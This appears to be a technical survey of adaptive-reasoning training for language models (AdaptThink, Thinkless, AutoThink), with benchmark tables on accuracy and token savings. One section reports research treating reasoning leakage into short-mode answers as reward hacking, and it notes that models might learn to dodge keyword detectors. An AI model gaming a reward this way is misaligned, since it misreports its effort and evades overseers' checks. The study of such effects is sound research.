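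To keep all three modes in use, the method adds a balance term to each advantage after subtracting the group mean:

$$A_i\leftarrow A_i+\beta\left(\tfrac13-f_i\right)$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of freely chosen responses in the same mode as rollout $i$, and $\beta$ is 1 for most of training. If only 5% of responses use NoThink, a correct NoThink answer gains 0.28. Positive corrections apply only to correct answers and negative ones only to wrong answers, so the term never rewards a wrong answer. Wrong Long answers are exempt from the negative correction because Long handles the hardest problems. When Long dominates, the term can act only through positive corrections to correct answers in the rarer modes, and it has no effect on a mode the model has stopped sampling.

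The starting model never outputs a mode label on its own. For the first 45 steps, the trainer forces two of the eight rollouts for each question into each mode and leaves the other two free. At first the free rollouts start reasoning without a label and get a reward of −0.5 each. Even if all six forced rollouts are wrong and get a reward of 0, the group mean is −0.125, so each forced rollout has an advantage of +0.125. The model therefore learns to output a mode label even before any mode has produced a correct answer. The first free rollouts with a mode label appeared around step 20.

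### Results over three seeds

Kassenaar and colleagues trained for 90 steps with three random seeds. They trained three comparison models, each forced into a single mode throughout. Each cell gives average accuracy, with tokens per response in brackets. The AIME column averages the 2024 and 2025 problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.6% (4,743) | 83.1% (1,930) | 24.8% (12,266) |
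| NoThink only | 66.8% (1,096) | 75.7% (336) | 12.1% (3,768) |
| Short only | 72.7% (2,030) | 75.6% (440) | 19.2% (7,259) |
| Long only | 80.2% (4,507) | 83.7% (1,665) | 26.4% (11,881) |
| Free choice | 78.2% (2,810) | 78.1% (459) | 24.9% (10,716) |

On MATH-500, the model that chose its own mode used 41% fewer tokens than the untrained model and scored 1.4 points lower in accuracy. A random mixture of the Short-only and Long-only models with the same average length would score about 75.1%, so choosing the mode for each question added about three points. The result was fairly stable, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across seeds.

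On GSM8K, the model used 76% fewer tokens but lost five points, although Kassenaar and colleagues describe the loss across benchmarks as one to two points. The reward may explain the larger loss, because it favours NoThink whenever the NoThink-only model is more than 81% as accurate as the Long-only model, and on GSM8K it is about 90% as accurate. On AIME, accuracy did not fall, but the model saved only 13% of tokens. A random mixture of the two modes would do about as well, so there is little sign that the model selects usefully among very hard problems.

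The model still used all three modes at the end of training, at 20% NoThink, 32% Short and 47% Long. The last 30 steps also tested whether the split depended on the reward. From step 60, every correct answer earned 1 regardless of mode or length, and the trainer reduced the balance term to zero by step 85. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 76.4% to 78.3% over this stage, and no mode disappeared. This is encouraging, but the model trained for only five steps after the balance term reached zero, whereas AutoThink's model kept both modes for 440 steps under its plain reward.

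It is less certain that the caps prevented the collapse. No run on MATH omitted them, and the MATH and Countdown runs also differed in task, number of modes, use of a warm-up and rewards. The caps applied only during training. Without the cap, the NoThink-only model averaged 3,768 tokens on AIME, almost four times the limit. Training had shortened the model's responses but had not taught it to stay within a fixed limit on harder problems.

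### Reasoning words in short answers

Leakage is extended reasoning in a response labelled as short mode. Zhang and colleagues checked for it in AdaptThink by searching short-mode responses for words typical of reasoning traces, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Such words appeared in 4.2% of the trained 7B model's short-mode responses, up from 0.9% when the original model answered the same questions with an empty thinking block. For the 1.5B model, the share fell from 8.2% to 7.9%.

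Average length grew by about a quarter in both models, from 341 tokens to 426 in the larger and from 665 to 826 in the smaller. The 1.5B model's responses became longer without using more of the telltale words, so a keyword search can miss part of the change. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving no reward to responses that contain hidden reasoning, but they didn't test this. If the detector were a keyword list, the model might learn to avoid the words.

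Using a model as the judge gives much higher figures. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B classify short-mode responses from three Qwen3 models, and it labelled 92% to 100% of them as containing reasoning outside the thinking block. But the category included any step-by-step reasoning in the visible answer, so an ordinary worked solution could count. The results also include no ordinary instruction-following model for comparison. They show that Qwen3's short-mode responses contain step-by-step reasoning, but not that they contain long, self-correcting traces.

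### Leakage as a way to earn the premium

*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats leakage as reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The paper measures response lengths in each mode for several published models, all based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Each cell gives the average number of tokens in the short mode, then in the long mode. The last row is the paper's own method.

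| Model | AIME 2024 | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| Thinkless | none, 11,439 | 467, 8,649 |
| AdaptThink, δ = 0.05 | 4,076, 11,137 | 2,314, 9,268 |
| AutoThink, after stage 1 | 10,845, 11,976 | 3,806, 10,033 |
| AutoThink, after stage 3 | 4,537, 10,655 | 2,759, 7,130 |
| Thinking-Based Non-Thinking | 995, 8,633 | 937, 6,086 |

After AutoThink's first stage, short-mode responses on AIME were 91% as long as long-mode ones. The models differ in which problems they send to each mode, so small differences between rows mean little. Thinkless had the shortest short-mode answers, with the fewest reasoning words. This is probably because its warm-up on concise solutions taught it a distinct short style before any premium could reward it for putting reasoning in short answers.

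A single cap for all questions can be too loose for easy questions and too tight for hard ones. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averages 978 tokens on GSM8K in the long mode and 2,190 on AIME in the short mode. A cap of 1,024 tokens would let many full reasoning traces on GSM8K count as short answers and would cut off most short-mode answers on AIME.

Gan and colleagues therefore cap the length of short-mode responses separately for each question. The cap is twice the average length of the solutions that follow the reasoning traces in the question's long rollouts, since such a solution should be about as long as an answer without a trace. If the group has no long rollouts, the cap is 1,000 tokens. The rewards are AutoThink's, except that a short-mode response over the cap gets −2 even if it is correct, while a wrong one within the cap gets −1.

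The penalty also makes the short mode harder to choose. If $q_S$ is the share of short responses that are correct within the cap and $o$ is the share that exceed it, the average short reward is $3q_S-1-o$. The short mode then breaks even with the long mode at

$$q_S=\frac{1+q_L+o}{3}$$

where $q_L$ is the long mode's accuracy. A model that often overruns can recover either by shortening its short answers or by switching to the long mode.

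In the ablation, leakage developed quickly without a cap. Under AutoThink's plain reward, reasoning words appeared in 3.9% of short-mode responses after 100 steps, 17.9% after 300 and 94.2% after 500, averaged over three benchmarks. With the per-question cap, the figures were 0%, 7.2% and 5.1%. The reward was otherwise the same, so this is good evidence that a premium attached to a label can produce leakage and that a suitable cap can largely prevent it. The model also used the short mode less, on 20.7% of Olympiad problems compared with 46.8% for the finished AutoThink model.

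### How much of the gain comes from leaked reasoning

Leakage can develop even without a premium. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 in the short mode alone, the 8B model's responses grew longer as its accuracy on AIME rose to 43%. Reflection words, such as "wait" and "hmm", rose from 1.3 to 13 per response. The original model already scored 74% in its long mode, so the gain might come from the model using that ability again. Zhu and colleagues tested this by intervening on the model in three ways.

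Zhu and colleagues first exaggerated the effect of training by multiplying the change in the weights. Tripling it raised short-mode accuracy to 72%, just under that of the original long mode. About half of the responses then contained the marker that closes a thinking block, even though the prompt had already closed an empty one. The marker usually came about nine-tenths of the way through, as it does in the long mode. The original model had not written it in any of 1,260 short-mode responses. They chose the multiplier using the same 90 problems on which they report accuracy, so the 72% may be a little high. The marker's appearance is harder to explain by anything other than the old long mode.

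Next, they exchanged part of the internal activations, the numbers that a model computes for each token. In each layer, they identified eight directions that separate the original model's two modes. When they replaced the trained model's values along those directions with the original model's, accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%. The original model's accuracy was 18.9%, so the exchange removed 75% of the gain from training. The reverse exchange raised the original model's accuracy to 30.0%, half of the gain. Exchanging values along eight directions chosen for their general variability removed only 22% of the gain and transferred 25%. These shares are rough, because each condition has only 180 responses and a four-point error in one accuracy would shift a share by about 18 percentage points.

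The third intervention traced the effect to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A few heads attend strongly to the empty thinking block in the prompt. When Zhu and colleagues blocked that attention in the 5% of heads where it was strongest, the original 8B model's activations moved 78% of the way to their long-mode position. Training had acted partly through the same heads, since copying the output of one of them from the trained model into the original reproduced 44% of the shift.

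Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, reached a similar conclusion with more training methods. They trained two Qwen3 models and MiniCPM4.1-8B in the short mode, using GRPO, supervised fine-tuning or self-distillation, and tested them on 120 competition problems. They measured how far each trained model had drifted along a single direction from the original model's short mode towards its long mode, then subtracted that drift as the trained model generated answers. In the nine trained models that had improved and drifted towards the long mode, subtracting the drift removed 42% to 79% of the accuracy gain. For GRPO, the share was about half.

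Subtracting a direction from a model's activations does not always damage its answers. Two of the trained models had become worse and drifted away from the long mode, and subtracting that drift improved their answers. Subtracting a random direction had almost no effect.

Liu and Honavar point out that what remains after the subtraction may not be new ability, because one direction may not capture all of the leakage. There is also some evidence that training does more than switch the long mode back on. Zhu and colleagues pushed the original model's activations towards its long mode until it used about as many reflection words as the trained model. It then scored 29%, compared with 43% for the trained model. Liu and Honavar found that pushing the activations produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many reasoning words per point of accuracy gained as training did. Either training had also improved the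 reasoning, or adding one fixed direction to every token is a crude way to bring back the long mode.

In all of these experiments, the prompt set the mode. A model that chooses its own control token can also reason at length under the long-mode token, which may relieve some of the pressure to do so under the short-mode token. But a short premium adds to that pressure.

### Separate parameters for each mode

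Changes to the training data reduce leakage but don't eliminate it. Wang and colleagues combined several such changes and cut the average short-mode response on MATH-500 from 1,085 tokens to 585, and the number of reflection words from 5,917 to 522. In a later paper, the same group argues that some leakage will remain as long as both modes use the same parameters.

*Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each mode some parameters of its own. A language model's layers alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and feed-forward networks, which process each token separately. The method makes two copies of every feed-forward network, one for each mode, and the modes share everything else. A label in the prompt selects one set of copies for the entire response. The second set raises the total number of parameters to about 1.67 times the original,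 but the computation per token stays the same because each token passes through only one set.

They fine-tuned the model on 27,000 long traces and 27,000 short answers, after removing any short answer that contained reflection words. The baseline was a standard model trained on the same data. The table gives short-mode results for models trained from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B.

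| Model and benchmark | Standard: accuracy, tokens, reflection words | Separate networks: accuracy, tokens, reflection words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 35.3%, 8,665, 6.01 | 44.7%, 4,101, 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.3%, 1,040, 0.15 | 82.4%, 702, 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA Diamond | 46.0%, 2,514, 5.34 | 45.9%, 736, 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 30.0%, 2,910, 3.22 | 30.0%, 3,857, 0.00 |

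For Qwen3-4B, separation shortened short-mode responses on all three benchmarks, with little or no loss of accuracy and a large gain on AIME. Long-mode accuracy on AIME was about the same, at 61.3% compared with 60.0%. But 4,101 tokens is still long for a mode meant to answer directly. In the last row, the reflection words disappeared while the responses grew by a third, so the two usual signs of leakage can move in opposite directions.

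Some leakage also remains in the shared attention layers. On AIME, models that started from Qwen2.5-7B, which had little training in long reasoning, averaged 0.02 reflection words per short answer, while those that started from the hybrid version of Qwen3-4B averaged 0.39.

The method requires the mode to be set before the model starts processing the question. If the model chose the control token itself, one would have to decide which networks should process the question until that choice is made, and perhaps process the question again afterwards. Wang and colleagues study only modes that the user selects.

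### When leakage is a fault

Users may have no reason to object to reasoning that leaks into a short-mode answer if the answer is correct and still shorter than a long-mode one. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang and colleagues trained three models from the same base, one on long answers, one on short answers and one on both. On MATH-500, the short-only model scored 53.1% with 430 tokens, and the long-only model scored 86.7% with 4,341. The hybrid's short mode leaked heavily, but it scored 77.4% with 2,971 tokens. Splitting questions at random between the two single-mode models to match that length would score about 75%, so the leaked reasoning raised accuracy about as much as using the same number of extra tokens on long answers would have.

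Removing leakage doesn't necessarily save many tokens overall either. Across five benchmarks, the model with per-question caps averaged 5,893 tokens per response with 41.0% accuracy, while the finished AutoThink model averaged 6,352 tokens with 40.0% accuracy. The capped model's short answers were about a third as long as AutoThink's, but it chose the long mode more often.

Reasoning that leaks into a short-mode answer is a fault even when the answer is right, because people may choose that mode for a quick or predictable response. A thinking block can hide reasoning from the reader, but leaked reasoning becomes part of the answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) counts leakage as a defect in models that process images and text, and its definition includes narration of the process, self-correction and repeated fragments of analysis. Leakage was the most common of the four faults measured, averaging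 12.75% across 50 combinations of model and mode, and the imbalance between the faults was greater with thinking turned off.

During training, leakage also distorts the comparison that the control token depends on. The short mode's success rate includes questions that the model solved by reasoning at length, and the premium rewards the model for tokens it did not save. The think rate also becomes misleading, because it can fall while the number of tokens hardly changes. Reporting each mode's average response length alongside the think rate would reveal this.

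Penalizing tokens as well as labels weakens the incentive to write long answers in the short mode. Under Kassenaar and colleagues' decaying reward, a correct NoThink answer longer than about 1,600 tokens would earn less than a correct Long one, even without a cap. But the Countdown reward also decayed with length, and responses labelled Short still ran to about 1,000 tokens.

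## Whether the learned choice follows difficulty and what it saves

Thinkless and AdaptThink both reason at length far more often on competition problems than on school arithmetic, and both use far fewer tokens than the models they started from. But training can also save tokens by shortening the long traces, and reinforcement learning can raise accuracy without any choice of mode, so neither token count nor accuracy alone measures the effect of choosing a mode.

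### The main results of Thinkless and AdaptThink

In the table, "before" means the original distilled DeepSeek model reasoning at length on every question. Minerva Algebra is a set of algebra problems. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and Zhang and colleagues used it to see whether the learned choice carries over from mathematics to other subjects.

| Model | Benchmark | Before: accuracy, tokens | After: accuracy, tokens | Think rate |
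|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinkless 1.5B | GSM8K | 83.5%, 1,919 | 84.2%, 624 | 13.3% |
| | Minerva Algebra | 95.8%, 3,029 | 94.6%, 1,144 | 25.9% |
| | MATH-500 | 86.1%, 5,675 | 81.8%, 2,555 | 51.6% |
| | AIME 2024 | 28.0%, 18,063 | 27.3%, 7,099 | 100% |
| AdaptThink 1.5B | GSM8K | 79.0%, 978 | 83.1%, 480 | 13.1% |
| | MATH-500 | 80.6%, 4,887 | 82.0%, 1,782 | 23.2% |
| | AIME 2024 | 29.4%, 12,073 | 31.0%, 6,679 | 59.6% |
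| | MMLU | 35.7%, 1,724 | 42.2%, 1,055 | 83.6% |
| AdaptThink 7B | GSM8K | 87.9%, 682 | 91.0%, 309 | 0.4% |
| | MATH-500 | 90.2%, 3,674 | 92.0%, 1,875 | 23.4% |
| | AIME 2024 | 53.5%, 10,306 | 55.6%, 8,599 | 93.7% |
| | MMLU | 63.4%, 1,257 | 63.6%, 856 | 83.6% |

In all three models, the think rate rises from GSM8K to MATH-500 to AIME. It also rises with difficulty within MATH-500, where AdaptThink answered most level 1 problems in the short mode and used that mode less at each higher level. Fang and colleagues plotted the probability that Thinkless gives to its long control token on each MATH-500 problem, and the values spread smoothly between 0 and 1. A problem with a probability near 0 needed only direct calculation, while one near 1 depended on understanding and logical reasoning.

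In the 1.5B rows, Thinkless and AdaptThink start from the same original model, but the two groups measured its MATH-500 accuracy as 86.1% and 80.6%. Differences in test settings can evidently matter more than most of the changes in the table, so it is only safe to compare "before" with "after" within one group's results.

Thinkless lost 4.3 points on MATH-500, more than half of them during the warm-up. AdaptThink gained accuracy everywhere, including 6.5 points on MMLU for the 1.5B model. The MMLU gain may have little to do with reasoning. Before this training, the model scored 20.6% in its short mode, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must often have failed to state an answer in the expected form.

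### Savings from the choice and savings from shorter traces

Suppose that training changed only the think rate $p$, and that each mode kept its earlier average length, $T_L$ or $T_S$. Compared with reasoning on every question, the choice of mode would then save

$$(1-p)(T_L-T_S)$$

tokens per response. Any further saving must come from changes in the responses themselves. The table applies this estimate to the published figures. For Thinkless, it uses the lengths after the largest warm-up, before reinforcement learning.

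| Model | Benchmark | Total saving | From the choice of mode | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinkless 1.5B | GSM8K | 1,739 | 1,666 | 73 |
| | MATH-500 | 3,654 | 2,529 | 1,125 |
| | AIME 2024 | 11,586 | 0 | 11,586 |
| AdaptThink 1.5B | MATH-500 | 3,105 | 3,248 | −143 |
| | AIME 2024 | 5,394 | 3,993 | 1,401 |
| | MMLU | 669 | 249 | 420 |
| AdaptThink 7B | MATH-500 | 1,799 | 2,280 | −481 |
| | AIME 2024 | 1,707 | 528 | 1,179 |
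| | MMLU | 401 | 185 | 216 |

The estimate overstates how much the choice of mode saves, because it assumes that the questions sent to the long mode need traces of average length. Those questions are harder than average and need longer traces. The negative remainders probably reflect this and the growth of AdaptThink's short answers.

On school arithmetic and MATH-500, most of the token saving comes from skipping the reasoning trace. On AIME, Thinkless went from 18,063 tokens to 7,099 while reasoning at length on every problem, so the choice of mode contributed nothing to the saving. The 7B AdaptThink model also saved tokens on AIME mostly by shortening its responses. On MMLU, over half of the saving came from changes in the responses themselves.

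*When2Think* shows the same pattern outside mathematics. On 1,300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its 1.5B model used 8% fewer tokens than the original model on easy questions, 15% fewer on medium ones and 16% fewer on hard ones. The think rate fell by only 4.0, 1.3 and 0.4 percentage points at those three levels, so nearly all of the saving on the harder questions must have come from shorter reasoning traces.

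### Simple rivals

Some very simple methods compare well with Thinkless on easy questions. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the small model that supplied the short answers for Thinkless's training, scores 85.7% with 447 tokens when it answers every question itself, while Thinkless scores 84.2% with 624. The router based on a 7B model, described earlier, also scored slightly higher than Thinkless on GSM8K with fewer tokens, although its count probably leaves out the tokens used by the router itself.

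On MATH-500, one can compare Thinkless with a coin toss between the two models it learned from or started from. Sending 51.6% of the problems at random to the original reasoning model and the rest to the short-answer teacher would give about 81.2% accuracy with 3,275 tokens. Thinkless reached 81.8% with 2,555. It therefore saved about a fifth of the tokens, but its accuracy was hardly better than chance assignment would give, partly because the warm-up had weakened both modes. (Fang and colleagues' own random router scored only 76.1% at a think rate of 48%. That is no better than the short-answer teacher alone, so it seems a weak baseline.)

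Thinkless is more convincing on mixed workloads. Fang and colleagues also tried merging, which averages the weights of a reasoning model and an ordinary one to get shorter traces. One merged model nearly matched Thinkless on GSM8K, scoring 83.8% with 747 tokens, but it solved only 17.3% of AIME problems and used 10,615 tokens.

The strongest baseline in the AdaptThink paper always reasons at length. Zhang and colleagues retrained it on the same questions with a reward that penalises long responses. At 1.5B, the baseline scored 85.0% on MATH-500 with 3,007 tokens, while AdaptThink scored 82.0% with 1,782. At 7B, their results on AIME were nearly the same: the baseline scored 54.0% with 8,633 tokens and AdaptThink 55.6% with 8,599. The advantage of a short mode shows on GSM8K, where AdaptThink's 7B model used 309 tokens and the baseline used 756.

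### An independent test by difficulty level

*When2Think* tested the released Thinkless and AdaptThink models and several others with the same prompt and scoring procedure. These are the results for 1.5B models on three of the five MATH-500 levels, with accuracy followed by tokens. ThinkPrune and DeepScaleR-Preview always reason at length. ThinkPrune was trained under a length limit that gradually tightened, while DeepScaleR-Preview was trained with plain reinforcement learning on the same questions as Thinkless and AdaptThink.

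| Model | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, always long | 92.1%, 1,199 | 85.7%, 2,530 | 71.0%, 6,830 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, always short | 94.0%, 346 | 87.8%, 499 | 51.8%, 774 |
| AdaptThink | 94.4%, 512 | 89.3%, 1,029 | 65.2%, 2,525 |
| Thinkless | 95.8%, 1,374 | 91.6%, 2,669 | 71.3%, 5,668 |
| ThinkPrune | 93.0%, 770 | 90.3%, 1,421 | 66.6%, 3,068 |
| DeepScaleR-Preview | 94.0%, 1,250 | 93.9%, 2,135 | 75.8%, 4,703 |

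AdaptThink saves more than half of the tokens at every level, but at level 5 it also loses 5.8 points of accuracy. This is close to the five-point loss that its reward allows for a short answer, so the model may be doing roughly what it was trained to do. ThinkPrune makes a similar trade at level 5 without a short mode. At level 1, AdaptThink uses a third fewer tokens than ThinkPrune.

The same contrast appears at 7B. LASER, another method that shortens traces without a short mode, averaged 953 tokens at level 1, compared with 420 for AdaptThink, and 2,717 at level 5, compared with 3,186. A short mode helps most on questions that need almost no working, while shortening the traces can save at least as much on hard ones.

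In this test, Thinkless used its short mode for only 14.7% of the modified grade-school problems in GSM-Plus, although in its own paper it had used that mode for 86.7% of GSM8K. Its few short answers to the Olympiad problems averaged 9,785 tokens, whereas Gan and colleagues had measured 467. The prompt may be responsible, because it asked every model for a step-by-step solution, though AdaptThink received the same prompt and still used its short mode for 87.5% of GSM-Plus. If the prompt is the cause, a short instruction can override much of what Thinkless learned about choosing a mode.

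AdaptThink's choice does not track difficulty perfectly across benchmarks. It used the short mode for 80.5% of the Olympiad problems but only 58.7% of Minerva, a set of undergraduate science questions. AdaptThink was trained only on mathematics, and unfamiliar wording may make it revert to reasoning at length.

### Why the long mode's accuracy falls

After successful training, the long mode often has lower accuracy than the short mode. On the Olympiad problems, the *When2Think* model got at least one of three attempts right on 90.5% of the questions it answered in the short mode and 57.5% of those it answered in the long mode. As in the Thinkless run, the long mode is left with the harder questions, so its lower accuracy doesn't mean that reasoning hurt.

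The long mode's lower score is evidence that the model sorts questions by difficulty. If the model chose at random, both modes would receive equally hard questions and the long mode would usually score higher. *Learning When to Think*, which has three modes, makes the same argument and supports it with MATH difficulty levels that the model never saw in training.

However, the reversal doesn't show that the model chooses the right mode for each question. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* takes the short mode's higher accuracy as a sign that the model picks the more appropriate strategy, but the same reversal could occur if the model sent too many questions of medium difficulty to the short mode. Forcing the model to answer the same questions in both modes would show whether its choices are right.

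### Gains from reinforcement learning and the limits of AIME

A fair baseline for adaptive training is a model with the same training but only one mode, rather than the original model, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems usually raises accuracy. AdaptThink's models gained 2.4 and 2.3 points on average over the original models, which Zhang and colleagues present as a benefit of adaptive thinking. But the always-long model with a length penalty gained 2.0 points at 1.5B, and AdaptThink gained 5.5 points when its reward had no short bonus.

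DeepScaleR-Preview comes close to such a baseline, although it was trained for longer. In the *When2Think* test, it solved 58.0% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in three attempts, using 8,473 tokens per response. The original model solved 46.0% with 14,195 tokens, and AdaptThink solved 44.7% with 5,806. The *When2Think* model solved 56.0% with 10,236, so plain reinforcement learning did at least as well on these problems with fewer tokens. A version of *When2Think* that never learned a short mode solved 57.3% with 10,046 tokens, about the same as the full method, which reasoned at length on every AIME problem.

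AdaptThink's gains on AIME, 1.6 and 2.1 points, are within the sampling error, so they are weak evidence of improvement. For a model that solves 30% of the problems, one pass over 30 questions has a standard error of up to 8.4 points. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question, which reduces the sampling error to about 2 points for one model and 3 for the difference between two. Taking more samples also wouldn't show how the models would do on 30 different questions, or how another training run would turn out.

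The choice of checkpoint adds some doubt about AdaptThink's results. Training lasted 314 steps, and Zhang and colleagues took the 1.5B model from step 300 and the 7B model from step 150, where accuracy and length were well balanced. If they judged that balance on the test benchmarks, the published figures slightly overstate performance. The 7B checkpoint also comes from less than halfway through training, so we can't tell from its results whether its mix of modes would have stayed stable.

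### Thinkless and AdaptThink from the same start

*Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (February 2026) avoids several of these problems by training Thinkless and AdaptThink from the same warm-up models and averaging AIME results over 32 runs. At 1.5B, as reported earlier, the adaptive methods reached nearly equal think rates. The 7B results also include O1-Pruner, which shortens traces but always reasons, and RouteLLM, which trains an external router to choose between separate long- and short-reasoning models. The last column averages over MATH-500 and two years of AIME.

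| Method | MATH-500: accuracy, tokens, think rate | AIME 2024: accuracy, tokens, think rate | Change in accuracy (points), tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 90.6%, 8,309, 100% | 65.6%, 29,936, 100% | – |
| Always short | 75.1%, 1,890, 0% | 25.5%, 10,464, 0% | −31.6, −70.1% |
| Warm-up only | 86.3%, 5,619, 54.8% | 50.9%, 23,484, 57.5% | −11.3, −27.3% |
| O1-Pruner | 87.9%, 5,567, 100% | 62.4%, 25,977, 100% | −2.6, −12.9% |
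| RouteLLM | 88.2%, 3,121, 18.2% | 55.3%, 24,011, 68.8% | −6.8, −24.4% |
| AdaptThink | 91.1%, 3,462, 22.2% | 65.2%, 18,123, 87.9% | 0.0, −39.9% |
| Thinkless | 89.8%, 3,302, 21.4% | 64.0%, 18,172, 86.2% | −0.5, −41.6% |
| The paper's own method | 92.4%, 3,403, 22.4% | 69.2%, 17,762, 12.5% short | +3.6, −43.9% |

AdaptThink forces an even split of modes and Thinkless reweights the control token, but the two perform nearly equally well. Both kept the always-long model's accuracy with about 40% fewer tokens. This result is better evidence for the approach than either original paper gives.

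RouteLLM isolates the effect of choice unusually well, because routing leaves the two underlying models unchanged. If those are the always-long and always-short models in the table, random routing at the same think rate would score about 77.9% on MATH-500. RouteLLM scored 88.2%, about ten points higher. On AIME 2024 it beat random routing by only about two points. Telling easy school problems from hard ones is evidently much easier than telling which competition problems a model can solve without a reasoning trace.

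By the earlier estimate, the choice of mode accounts for all of AdaptThink's saving on MATH-500 but only a fifth of it on AIME 2024, partly because the short mode averages over 10,000 tokens on AIME. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's short mode also gave long responses on AIME 2024, though less so. It used 4,062 tokens and scored 24%, against 11,394 tokens and 63% in the long mode.

AdaptThink's 1.5B model reasoned at length on 59.6% of AIME 2024 problems in Zhang and colleagues' original run and on 95.8% here. The average accuracy gap between the modes can't explain this difference, because the short mode trailed the long mode by 15 to 17 points before training in both cases. The balanced warm-up or the longer training limit might explain it.

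### HRBench: prompting, routing, switching and training

Ning and colleagues compared a wider range of strategies in HRBench (May 2026). They ran each one without training and after three kinds of training, on two mathematics benchmarks, one in science and two in programming:

- Prompting: an instruction tells the model to keep its trace empty for simple problems, brief for medium ones and thorough for complex ones.
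- Routing: a separate call to the model first rates the question, then sets the mode or a limited thinking budget.
- Switching: the model answers in the short mode, and if its word choices look uncertain, it discards that answer and starts again in the long mode.

They also rebuilt 12 published methods, including AdaptThink. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B, the only model they trained. Token counts are in thousands. GRPO here rewards correct answers, with a bonus for using fewer tokens than the long mode would. The average includes a fifth benchmark, Codeforces.

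| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 85.0%, 9.1 | 70.0%, 23.1 | 54.5%, 15.9 | 21.6%, 16.1 | 40.9%, 16.4 |
| Always short | 86.8%, 1.7 | 53.3%, 12.8 | 53.0%, 3.1 | 35.9%, 5.0 | 42.4%, 5.5 |
| Prompting | 85.4%, 6.5 | 80.0%, 20.2 | 63.1%, 12.2 | 29.9%, 11.7 | 47.6%, 12.4 |
| Routing | 85.8%, 6.2 | 73.3%, 22.4 | 52.0%, 11.1 | 29.9%, 15.1 | 44.1%, 14.3 |
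| Switching | 84.8%, 11.1 | 63.3%, 32.7 | 55.6%, 18.4 | 43.1%, 20.8 | 45.8%, 21.2 |
| AdaptThink | 86.4%, 5.8 | 73.3%, 20.8 | 54.0%, 10.5 | 31.1%, 13.2 | 45.0%, 12.9 |
| Prompting with GRPO | 86.2%, 4.1 | 80.0%, 14.8 | 63.0%, 8.2 | 30.1%, 7.8 | 47.9%, 8.5 |
| Routing with GRPO | 85.8%, 2.1 | 73.3%, 7.1 | 54.0%, 3.9 | 30.5%, 5.8 | 44.6%, 5.0 |

Prompting alone did better than AdaptThink with similar compute. Tu and colleagues had found that telling the distilled 1.5B model to decide whether to reason at length based on a problem's difficulty made no meaningful difference, so newer models with a built-in switch may have learned to follow such an instruction.

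AdaptThink scored 4.1 points higher than the always-long baseline and used 21% fewer tokens. Its lead over the always-short baseline comes almost entirely from AIME, where it solved six more of the 30 problems. On MATH-500 and both programming benchmarks, it was less accurate than the always-short baseline and used more than twice as many tokens. If every question counted equally, instead of every benchmark, the always-short baseline would lead AdaptThink by 58.3% to 57.4%.

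Training saved many tokens, and Ning and colleagues conclude that it mainly teaches models when to skip reasoning. The table can't establish this for prompting, because GRPO updates the whole model there and may only shorten its reasoning traces. Ning and colleagues did find that this model sometimes summarised steps it should have worked through.

The result for routing with GRPO is hard to interpret. Training changed only the router and left the answering model frozen, yet the average token count on AIME fell to 7,100, well below even the always-short mode. The limited thinking budgets might explain this. It is still surprising that accuracy was exactly 73.3% before and after all three kinds of training, while token use fell by two-thirds. The AIME scores for prompting and switching didn't change either, even where training changed the model itself.

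The AIME results for switching also suggest that these numbers are noisy. All 30 problems triggered a second attempt in the long mode, yet switching solved two fewer problems than always using the long mode.

### Larger models, code and agents

Evidence about large models comes mainly from HRBench and involves no training. Kimi-K2.5, with 1.1 trillion parameters, scored 80.8% with prompting, using 7,400 tokens on average, and 73.9% when it always reasoned, using 8,900. Some of that gain may come from the prompt's wording rather than a better choice of mode. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, also gained about seven points from prompting but saved no tokens.

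Routing gave less consistent results. On Seed-OSS-36B, routing scored 39.2%, while a random mixture of the always-long and always-short modes would score about 39.6% using the same number of tokens. On gpt-oss-20B, routing scored 29.2% and the random mixture would score about 29.7%. These two models' own judgements of difficulty therefore gave no benefit over random choice on average, although routing beat the random mixture by about four points on Kimi-K2.5. It is still unknown whether reinforcement learning would improve the choice in models of this size.

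Results on code and science are mixed. Qwen3.5-9B, trained with AdaptThink on mathematics, did not learn that its short mode was better for programming. The Qwen3-8B model that Kim and colleagues trained through its control token alone chose between modes no better than chance in both areas. On GPQA, however, the method from the February comparison scored 50.4% with 11,826 tokens, while always reasoning scored 47.5% with 24,135. It used the short mode for 31.3% of the questions, which by the earlier estimate explains about 40% of the saving in tokens. On Llama 3.1-8B, the same method cut tokens on MATH-500 by 60% and raised accuracy from 89.8% to 90.8%.

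Agents act over many steps, so they face this choice repeatedly. Looking up an object may need no reasoning, while recovering from a failed plan may need a lot. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) puts a control token at the start of every turn. The agent then either writes out its reasoning or uses a latent block, a fixed amount of internal computation that produces no readable text.

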